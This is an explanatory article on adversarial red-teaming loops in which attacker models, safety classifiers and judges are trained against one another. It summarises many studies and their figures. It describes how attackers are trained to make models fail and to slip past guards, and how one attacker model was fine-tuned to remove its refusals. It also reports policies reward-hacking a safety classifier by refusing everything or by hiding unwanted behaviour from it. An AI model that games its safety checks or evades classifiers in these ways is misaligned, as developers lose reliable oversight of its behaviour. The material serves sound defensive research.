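# Adversarial red-teaming loops between policy models and safety classifiers

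## The models in the loop and what each is trained to do

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. With language models, the attack is usually a piece of text, and the fault is a reply or action that the developer does not want, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or sending a user's private data to a stranger. For a long time people wrote these attacks by hand. In an adversarial red-teaming loop, a model writes them, the developer retrains the target model on the attacks that worked, and the attacking model then searches for new attacks on the retrained version. A round is one update of the attacking model followed by one update of the target model.

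### The four roles

The policy model is the language model that answers users or acts for them, and the loop is meant to keep its behaviour safe. The name comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward), where "policy" can mean any model that learns from a reward. Usage varies between papers, and *RSafe* (2025) applies the word to a safety classifier because the classifier is the model being trained.

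A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that scores how likely content is to be unwanted. It may read the user's prompt, the policy's reply or the policy's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing a reply). *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical guard. It labels a conversation safe, controversial or unsafe and gives a category of harm. For replies, it also indicates whether the reply was a refusal. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Which mode scores better depends on the benchmark. On the Aegis prompt benchmark, the largest version's F1 score, which combines how much it catches with how often its flags are right, was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Datasets differ in which content is labelled harmful, so whether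 an item counts as a miss depends partly on who labelled it.

The attacker looks for inputs on which the classifier or the policy fails. Some developers prompt an ordinary language model to do this, without changing its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Others train the attacker so that it improves as the loop runs. The defender is the classifier, the policy or both, depending on which the loop trains to withstand the attacker.

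A judge then decides whether the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The paper distinguishes the judge from the standard it approximates, which is roughly an expert's ruling on whether the reply broke the rules. The people running a loop generally have no direct access to that standard. A judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another model. It is often a safety classifier, which can make the literature confusing at first because the same classifier may be the target in one loop and the judge in another.

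### Labels, rewards and the KL penalty

A classifier usually learns from labels. It gives each text a probability *p* of being harmful, and training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that grows with the distance between *p* and the label. For a harmful text, the standard loss, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*. A harmful text scored at 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. One scored at 0.05, which the classifier probably let through, has a loss of about 3.0, some sixty times larger. Red-teaming a classifier is useful because it finds missed attacks, which change the weights far more in training than another example of an attack it already catches.

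Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of correct answers to copy. The model produces an output, the judge or another scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every output earns the same reward, the rewards provide no training signal, which is a practical problem for an attacker that never succeeds. Rewards can be crude. The guard in *RSafe* gets full reward for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one, with no credit for its reasoning.

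Left unchecked, a model in this kind of training may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs statistically close to those of its starting version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, subtract it from the reward *R*:

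$$A_t = R - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

The sum runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) from position *t* to the end of the output. The numerator is the probability that the current model gives the token, and the denominator is the probability that the starting version gave it. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting version. A token whose probability has not changed adds nothing to the penalty. If the starting version gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the current model gives it 0.6, the ratio is 2 and the token adds β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

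### Recall, false positives and attack success

Recall is the share of unwanted items that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Most classifiers output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the content. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one is nearly useless alone; a classifier that flags everything, for example, has perfect recall.

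Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted result, as scored by the judge. For a classifier on its own, this is one minus its recall on the attacks. For a policy behind a classifier, it counts only attacks that pass the classifier and then draw a harmful reply from the policy.

Papers also differ in how they measure attack success. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts when it tracks successive models. The difference can be large. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at each case, each with a 10% chance of success, the expected success rate is 10% per attempt but about 65% per case.

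### Which weights change, and on what signal

The simplest arrangement sets the attacker against the classifier alone. The attacker writes harmful texts that the classifier might pass, the judge confirms that they are harmful, and the developer adds them to the training data with the right label. Training on these labelled texts changes the classifier's weights. The policy's weights stay the same, and the loop can run without a policy. The attacker may or may not be trained. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) only prompted a model to write some of the attacks for their training data, whereas DuoGuard, an earlier system that Liu and colleagues describe, updates the attack generator along with the classifier. When the attacker is trained, it is rewarded for harmful text that the classifier passes. A judge has to check that the text is harmful, because otherwise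 the attacker could earn its reward by writing innocent text, which the classifier would be right to pass.

In the second arrangement, the attacker targets the policy, and a classifier or a reward model (a model trained to score replies) acts as judge. Training uses rewards to update the policy's weights and usually the attacker's as well, while the judge stays fixed. Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender, which is the policy. The model first rewrites a seed prompt as an attack, then responds to it as the defender. The defender gains a fixed amount when its response is harmless and loses the same amount when it is harmful, and the attacker receives the opposite. The defender also earns a separate reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

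With both reward amounts set to 1 for illustration, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for giving a harmful answer to it, 2 for answering a harmless prompt well, and 0 for refusing a harmless prompt. If every training prompt were harmful, a defender could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Some seed prompts are therefore harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look dangerous and is rewarded when the defender refuses one. To preserve the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the attacker loses reward if its rewriting turns a harmless seed into a harmful prompt or the reverse.

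Co-training updates both the attacker and the defender, either in turn or at the same time, while static adversarial training keeps the attacker frozen. OpenAI used both methods with its attacker GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red at the same time as a collection of defenders, and the finished attacker then generated training attacks for a later model, GPT-5.6.

The remaining arrangement has no attacker. The policy replies to a fixedset of prompts, the classifier scores each reply, and the score is the policy's reward. Only the policy's weights change. The policy takes on the attacker's role, because it is trained to find replies that a fixed classifier will pass. It can do this by behaving well, but also by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that, with the guard's verdict as the only reward, the policy reached near-perfect safety through an extremely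 high refusal rate. The team turned to a hybrid reward, which raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97. A policy may also evade the classifier by keeping the unwanted behaviour in a form that the classifier no longer flags.

These last two arrangements are more similar than they look. A defender in Self-RedTeam also gets its reward from a model's judgment of its replies. The attacker supplies harder prompts but does not make that judgment more reliable.

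### One round, with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, an attacker writes 10,000 harmful prompts and the classifier misses 800, for a recall of 92%. The developer retrains the classifier on the prompts it missed and runs all 10,000 again. The classifier now misses 100, for a recall of 99%. The developer then updates the attacker against the retrained classifier. The attacker writes 10,000 new prompts and the classifier misses 500, for a recall of 95%.

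The classifier now has a miss rate of 1% on known attacks and 5% on attacks from an attacker that has had time to adjust. The 1% shows whether retraining worked on the known attacks. It probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because the classifier was trained on those 800 misses and a network can memorise its training data. A careful developer keeps some attacks from each round out of training and tests on them. The 5% matters most to anyone who expects new attacks.

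The drop from the original 8% to the new 5% does not show that the classifier improved by three points, because the attacks changed too, and a larger sample would not fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that an attack success rate estimates a rate in a wider population of attacks, so two rates from different populations estimate different quantities. They liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

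The developer could check whether retraining helped by running the new prompts through the old classifier as well. If the old version misses 2,000 of them, retraining has cut the misses by three quarters on attacks that were not in its training data. If it misses the same 500, retraining did nothing for this batch, and the fall from 8% to 5% is due to easier attacks. Neither result measures false positives, because the example contains no harmless prompts.

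### Origins

The loop predates the chatbots it now protects, and its early versions used people as attackers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) borrowed a scheme from secure programming and applied it to a classifier of offensive messages. They trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far and started another round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The workers' average score was 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

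They also tested each classifier on held-out attacks from every round. The table shows the recall, which provides real figures to compare with the invented example. The last row is a control classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained after round 1 | 70% | 0% | 22% |
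| Retrained after round 2 | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Retrained after round 3 | 86% | 59% | 50% |
| Control | 58% | 20% | 8% |

The zeros are by design, because a message entered the collection only if the classifier at the time had passed it. The bottom two rows show that extra data alone did little against the later attacks, so the gain came from collecting messages the classifier had missed. They also show that the final classifier did much better on the oldest attacks than on the newest. Each cell is based on only 100 offensive messages, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. The difference between 59% and 50% could therefore be noise, but the difference between 86% and 50% is too large to be.

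The classifier became less precise on the original Wikipedia comments, where the share of flagged comments that were offensive dropped from 85% to 71%. Its resistance also did not carry over well to a new kind of attack. When workers attacked the final classifier with replies inside a conversation, where an innocent-looking sentence can be cruel in context, the average score went back up to 2.89. According to an appendix, 77% of these messages got past both classifiers, which would fit a score well above 4, so the score rose, but it is unclear by how much.

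In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) pursued a harder target, a filter that would almost never fail. Their policy was a small language model that continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and they trained the classifier to reject any continuation in which a character came to harm. They attacked the classifier in three rounds. First, contractors wrote attacks by hand, then a language model paraphrased the successful ones, and finally contractors revised their attempts with the help of a software tool. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on all the data so far. When comparing rounds, they held the amount of training data constant, so more data cannot explain the gains.

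The main measure was the time a contractor needed to find one failure. With the tool, this rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 against the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the last figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67). This measure has an advantage over a miss rate because it does not depend on a fixed list of attacks. Still, doubling the time is a modest result for a setting where one failure is supposed to be a catastrophe, since a contractor with half an hour and the right tool could still expect to find one. The remaining failures looked mostly like weaknesses that earlier classifiers shared, since attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors.

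The retraining made no visible difference on ordinary story text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 harmful snippets, at a false-positive rate of about 25%. That rate is acceptable for a story generator because it can always produce another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chat assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be unusable. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the classifiers' reliability to the strict threshold and, without further tests, doubted that it would carry over to open-ended text.

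They also tried and failed to train a language model to do the attacking. Models have since taken over most of that work because, as OpenAI notes, human red-teaming cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

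## Training the attacking model

A trained attacker's behavior depends heavily on how its developers define the reward, and a careless definition produces an attacker that is very good at something other than red-teaming.

### The objective

For a prompt *x* and the target's reply *y*, a full version of the objective is the average of four terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, s(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} \;-\; c\cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is invalid}] \;+\; \lambda\, b(x) \right]$$

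The first term, *s*, is the judge's score for how badly the target failed. The second is the KL penalty, where π is the current attacker and π_ref is its starting version. The third subtracts a fixed amount *c* when the prompt breaks a rule about what counts as an attack, and the last adds a bonus *b* for prompts unlike earlier ones. Individual systems drop or change some of these terms.

Without *s*, nothing distinguishes an attack from any other text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) first used prompting alone to have Gopher, a large DeepMind model, write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. When they trained attackers on the classifier's score, the most successful one drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time.

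The KL penalty keeps the attacker from producing gibberish, and Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) added a separate fluency term for the same purpose in *Stable-GFlowNet*. But too strong a penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting version, which is bad at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several values of the penalty's weight, β, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* and found none that gave both effective and varied attacks.

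The validity condition is easy to write when it concerns form. Perez and colleagues wanted questions, so they gave any output without a question mark a reward of −3. Otherwise, the reward was −ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This is never negative, so a malformed output always scored lower than a failed attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with −0.2 for a malformed attack, 0 for a failed one and 0.2 for a success.

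Conditions on meaning, such as Self-RedTeam's rule that a rewritten prompt must keep its label, are harder to enforce. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of prompts its attacker found, and one is an ordinary question about how doctors treat an infection, which the classifier had labelled "specialized advice". The method trains the target model to refuse every prompt that scores high enough, so mistakes like this train it to refuse medical questions.

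### Getting the attacker started

Safety-trained models often refuse requests to write attacks. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary experiments. Refusals waste attempts and distort the measurement, because a target that isn't being attacked looks robust. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,724 examples to remove the refusals. The fine-tuned model still refused three times in 15 conversations, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of Gemini's apparent resistance came from the attacker's refusals. The attacker, which had been trained only on single prompts, also tended to drift from its objective in long conversations.

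Even a willing attacker needs some early successes to learn from, and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an untrained attacker has almost none against frontier models. If an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its batches of eight attempts will contain a success.

The common fix for both problems is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example attacks before reinforcement learning begins. It may not need many examples. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used 397 conversations, generated by another model playing both attacker and target. Without this step, the attacker often refused and could not do the task in later training. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) used about 2,000 generated examples. Perez and colleagues also started this way, fine-tuning Gopher on whichever of its half-million questions had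 drawn an offensive reply.

Perez and colleagues' fine-tuned model succeeded about as often as the same model prompted with a few examples, but its questions were less varied. They then used a KL penalty that measured the attacker's distance from the fine-tuned model. Such a penalty keeps the attacker close to the examples it was fine-tuned on, so if those examples leave out a whole kind of attack, the penalty makes the attacker less likely to find it.

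### Collapse onto one success

Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker used the same word in 78% of its questions. It had found one type of question that worked and kept generating versions of it. This repetition, called diversity collapse, is a serious problem for a loop because the attacker's output is the defender's training data. Training on thousands of rewordings of one question mostly improves how the defender handles that question, and the attacker's success rate does not reveal the problem.

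To make the questions more varied, they raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.3 to 0.4. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a question shares with the others. At the higher weight, the questions were about as varied as a set written by paid human adversaries and about as difficult for the chatbot, but the attacker succeeded less often than it had at the lower weight.

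Why does collapse happen at all? Hong and colleagues blame the objective, since neither the judge's score nor the KL penalty rewards finding anything new. That seems to be only part of the answer. Yun and colleagues give the formula for the attacker that would maximize the judge's score minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{s}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *s̄*(*x*) is the prompt's average score. If the starting version was equally likely to write two prompts, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.8, then with β at 0.1 the ideal attacker writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second, so it still produces both regularly. With β at 0.01, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty therefore makes even the ideal attacker narrow. With a stronger penalty, the ideal attacker is varied, and any collapse comes from the training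 procedure, which usually learns from the prompts the attacker is currently writing. Once the attacker stops writing some kind of attack, that kind earns no more rewards, so training can't bring it back. Errors in the rewards make this worse, and Kwon and colleagues report that the unstable rewards typical of red-teaming speed up the collapse.

Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the objective. The entropy bonus rewards randomness in the attacker's output, while the novelty rewards compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written during training. One novelty reward compares wording, using Self-BLEU. The other compares meaning, using the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. An attacker can earn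 the entropy bonus by choosing randomly from the same small set of prompts throughout training, but the novelty rewards shrink each time it repeats a prompt.

The attacker was GPT-2, an already old model with 137 million parameters. Against three target models without safety training, it matched or beat earlier methods on the share of toxic replies and produced clearly more varied prompts. The entropy bonus alone helped only slightly. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also fell short. Rewarding variety in the target's replies fell short too, because prompts the attacker has already used many times can still draw varied replies.

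They then attacked a safety-trained Llama 2 model, which had given no toxic replies on a standard test, and found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier labeled toxic. But the four examples in the main text are innocent questions, and the model's replies are polite and rather confused. The classifier gave these replies toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%. If the other 192 are similar, the attacker had mostly found a weakness in the classifier.

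Hong and colleagues note that the weight λ on the novelty reward needs tuning, since novelty can otherwise dominate the objective. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that in one setting, a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack and raised it on unfamiliar ones, which is a good tradeoff. Adding the same term to the best configuration made training collapse completely, and the researchers could not explain why. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), novelty rewards that rely on the attacker's history help at first but degrade as training continues.

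A deeper difficulty is that attackers can seem novel without finding new strategies. The attackers that *PIPETTE* (2026) examined could satisfy their diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training. Embedding distance does not solve this because, as *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out, it depends partly on what the attacker is asking for. Two requests on different subjects will look far apart even if the attacker uses the same trick for both.

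*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) replaced ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is trained to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should therefore appear half as often instead of disappearing. The attacker can also learn from stored prompts that it no longer writes. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead changed the task by giving the attacker a large set of generated goals, each with its own test of success, so an attacker that repeats a single trick will fail most of the tests.

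### Retraining the target to use up old successes

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrated on a few easy successes. Their method, Active Attacks, changes the target rather than the attacker's objective. The attacker trains for a while, and the program saves each prompt that the classifier scores above a threshold. The target is then instructed to write refusals to the saved prompts, and it trains on those refusals. Similar prompts now receive little reward, so the attacker has to find other kinds. The program also resets the attacker to its starting version, because an attacker that has specialized in one kind of prompt tends to keep producing it. After five rounds, a final attacker trains on the prompts from all of them.

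Active Attacks measures diversity using the harm categories that the classifier assigns. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they fall in the same category and 1 if they do not, so the average distance is the chance that two prompts picked at random differ in category. Six equally common categories would give 0.83. The paper introduced this measure because prompts from earlier methods had looked varied by embedding distance even though nearly all of them concerned one subject, such as finding out where somebody lives. The measure does not show whether an attacker uses one strategy or twenty within a category. In the paper's printed examples for one target, each earlier method stays within a single category, while Active Attacks reaches 6 of the 11. Diversity rose from round to round and levelled off after about five rounds. Retraining the target added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

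The more informative test was to train a target model on one method's attacks and then attack it with another's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four small target models. "Plain reward" is an attacker trained on the classifier's score with no diversity term, and "novelty reward" is a version of Hong and colleagues' method.

| Target trained on attacks from | Plain reward | Novelty reward | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
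|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Plain reward | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty reward | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows how collapse affects a defender. The target blocked practically every attack of the kind it had trained on but let through more than half of those from Active Attacks. A developer who tested it only against its own attacker would have missed this weakness.

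Yun and colleagues report an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different match-ups on a single target model. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version trained on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version trained on Active Attacks. The ratio is large mainly because 0.07% is so small, and the 31.28% varied widely over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Active Attacks' success rates of between 24% and 31% in the same match-up on the other three targets are more persuasive. All the attackers in the table share a base model and a judge, so the zeros in the last row may not hold for other kinds of attack. The researchers also checked that the retrained target kept its scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests do not measure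 over-refusal, which matters because the method may have taught its target to refuse medical questions.

Later work suggests that a changing target may delay collapse without preventing it. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared attackers with and without updates to the defender. The updates slowed the loss of diversity, but by iteration 24 the two groups had converged. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also describes falling attack diversity while attacker and defender trained together. The researchers tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choice random, but when they read the attacks, they found that neither had restored real variety. They concluded that the collapse happens at the level of strategies, so randomizing individual words does not prevent it. Active Attacks may preserve diversity better because it restarts the attacker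 each time, which limits how long any narrowing can last.

### Choosing between breadth and depth

If the attacker chooses strategies poorly, a developer can have another model choose them. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) left the attacker's weights unchanged and trained a very small network to choose its instructions. Each instruction combines one request with one or more tactics, drawn from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics gathered from the internet. With two tactics per instruction, there are over 8 trillion combinations, far too many to try them all.

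An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program must divide its trials between the options that have worked best so far and those it has hardly tried. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations, and the network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a random number for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty, and gives the attacker the combination with the highest number. A second model screens out off-topic attacks, a safety classifier judges the target's reply, and the program updates the network with the verdict. A combination that succeeds cannot be used again, so the network has to learn what successful combinations have in common.

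The width of the curves controls the balance between breadth and depth. Suppose one combination has an estimated success rate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.3. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.2 because the program has tried few similar combinations, it will beat the first in about one draw in six, compared with about one in 400 if its standard deviation were also 0.05.

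Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials at a wide setting, which favours exploring, and at a narrow one, which favours exploiting what already works. These are the results against Llama-3-70B, with one tactic per instruction. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between successful attacks, so a lower value means the attacks are more varied.

| Method | Success rate | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Similarity |
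|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (WildTeaming) | 8.8% | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Exploring | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Exploiting | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The exploring setting succeeded more often than random choice and found about 50% more requests, with no loss of variety on the similarity measure. The exploiting setting had nearly three times as many successes as the exploring one but used fewer distinct requests, so each successful request appears about four times on average. The exploring setting's smaller collection could well be better for training a defender. The choice depends on whether the developer wants to map the target's weaknesses or concentrate on the worst of them, and the method's main merit is that one number sets the balance. The pattern was similar on the other two targets. The training also transferred between targets. After training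 against the weaker Mistral-7B, the exploiting version succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further training, well below 45.0% but almost three times the random rate.

The paper also reports success on 93.4% to 100% of the harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a public benchmark. A behaviour counts as a success if any of up to 150 attempts works, so these figures are not comparable with the per-attempt rates in the table.

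Zymet and colleagues did not retrain their targets, so their experiment produced an attacker that a loop could use but did not test it over many rounds. Their network also cannot choose a tactic that is missing from the collection. *CoFiBreak* similarly cannot add new strategies to its list during training. It rewards the attacker for covering more of that fixed list, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. *PIPETTE* instead updates its record of strategies as the attacker trains and gives the attacker a bonus for going beyond it, so a strategy that earned the bonus early on does not keep earning it.

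## Retraining the classifier on what it missed

A successful attack can improve the classifier only after the developer turns it into training data. The retraining is ordinary supervised learning. The quality of the update depends mostly on which examples the developer includes and where they set the threshold afterwards.

### One update, step by step

The developer runs the attacker's texts through the current classifier and collects its mistakes. These should include harmless texts it flagged as well as harmful texts it passed.

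The labels then need checking. An attacker usually rewrites a seed text whose label is known, and some rewrites are no longer harmful. The classifier rightly passes such a text, but the program records a miss and labels the text harmful. Suppose an attacker rewrites 10,000 harmful seeds and 200 of the results are harmless. A classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate misses 490 of the 9,800 harmful texts and passes 190 of the harmless ones. The developer collects 680 apparent misses, of which 28% are mislabelled, compared with 2% of all the rewrites. If recall rises to 99% and the false-positive rate stays the same, the real misses drop to 98, and about two thirds of the collection is mislabelled. As the classifier improves, the loop depends more on the judge that checks the labels, which also makes mistakes.

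The training data needs harmless texts in the same disguises as the harmful ones. If every disguised text in the data is harmful, the classifier can reduce its loss by flagging the disguise itself, and it will then block harmless requests that look similar. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a guard that reads users' prompts. When trained on both kinds of disguised prompt, the guard passed 98.8% of PIQA, a set of everyday questions about physical objects, and 80.0% of JBB-Benign, a set of harmless requests that guards tend to block. Without the disguised harmless prompts, the pass rates dropped to 81.5% and 59.0%. When the researchers removed the harmless half of the training altogether, the rates dropped to 58.2% and 25.0%. Recall on harmful prompts rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at recall would have picked a guard that blocks about four in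 ten PIQA questions.

The developer then adds the new examples to the old ones. A few hundred misses will hardly affect training on two million older examples, but training on the misses alone can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary cases. The developer can train a new classifier from scratch on the combined data or continue training from the current weights, which takes less compute.

Retraining shifts the classifier's scores, so the developer has to reset the threshold. A threshold that flagged one harmless text in 1,000 might flag one in 200 after training on borderline attacks. Recall would rise too, so to see whether the classifier has improved, the developer adjusts the threshold to restore the old false-positive rate and measures recall there.

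Sharma and colleagues use two classifiers together, so they tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safeguards) within fixed limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than an unguarded one. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the limit was 5 points.

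### DuoGuard's algorithm

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the whole loop as an algorithm in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. They wanted a classifier for English, French, Spanish and German, but 81% of their two million labelled texts were in English, so their attacker, which they call a generator, had to supply examples in the other languages as well as difficult ones. The generator is an 8-billion-parameter model without the usual refusals, while the classifier, DuoGuard, has only half a billion parameters.

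A round works as follows:

1. For each seed text, the generator writes eight new texts in the target language. It gets one instruction for harmful seeds and another for harmless ones, and each new text inherits its seed's label.
2. A filter discards refusals and any text more than 200 characters longer or shorter than its seed. An untrained copy of the generator rates each text from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). A text with a harmless label needs a rating of 1 or 2 to enter the classifier's training data, and one with a harmful label needs 3 or more.
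3. The current classifier labels the texts, and the ones it gets wrong join the training data for good.
4. The developer trains a new classifier from scratch on the seeds and all the mistakes collected so far.
5. The generator trains on pairs of texts written from the same seed, one that fooled the classifier and one that did not.

The classifier gives a separate probability for each of 12 kinds of harm, and its loss adds up the cross-entropy for all of them:

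$$L_C = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\sum_{c=1}^{12}\Big[y_c \ln p_c(x) + (1-y_c)\ln\big(1-p_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

*S* is the training data, *y_c* is 1 if text *x* belongs to category *c* and 0 otherwise, and *p_c* is the classifier's probability for that category. For a harmless text, every *y_c* is 0, so any high probability adds to the loss. Training on harmless texts the classifier flagged therefore corrects false positives, just as training on harmful texts it passed corrects misses.

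The generator learns by direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on comparisons instead of numerical rewards. With DPO's usual logistic loss, the generator minimises

$$L_G = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

*x_w* is the text that fooled the classifier, *x_l* is the one that did not, *N* is the number of pairs, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each fraction is the generator's current probability for a text divided by the starting version's probability for it, as in a KL penalty. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the generator then makes *x_w* ten times as likely and *x_l* a tenth as likely, the loss falls only to about 0.67. With β this small, the generator can move far from its starting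 version before the loss levels off.

The pairs also discourage the generator from fooling the classifier by changing a text's meaning. When the generator does this, the text's safety rating does not match its label, so the text is never the preferred one in a pair. Such a text can be the rejected one if the seed has no suitable text that the classifier caught. A seed provides no pair if none of its texts both fool the classifier and have the right rating, so the generator will have fewer pairs to learn from as the classifier improves. Deng and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the loop converges to a Nash equilibrium.

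The table gives the English F1 scores for DuoGuard and Llama Guard 3, a guard from Meta with 16 times as many parameters.

| Benchmark | DuoGuard | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard's average lead of 11 points over Llama Guard 3 is impressive for such a small model, and it is also faster, taking 16 milliseconds per input compared with 59. But its seed data include the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so DuoGuard was trained on texts similar to those in these two benchmarks. Most of the remaining lead comes from RTP-LX. On the other three benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 is slightly ahead, averaging 69.3 to DuoGuard's 67.2.

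It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from attacking the classifier. Scores in French, Spanish and German rose sharply after the first round and levelled off after the second. About 87% of the text generated in the first round was in those languages, so the extra text alone may explain much of the gain. A control classifier trained on the same amount of generated text, without selecting for examples the classifier got wrong, would settle the question. Deng and colleagues did not run this control, though Dinan and colleagues ran a similar one in 2019.

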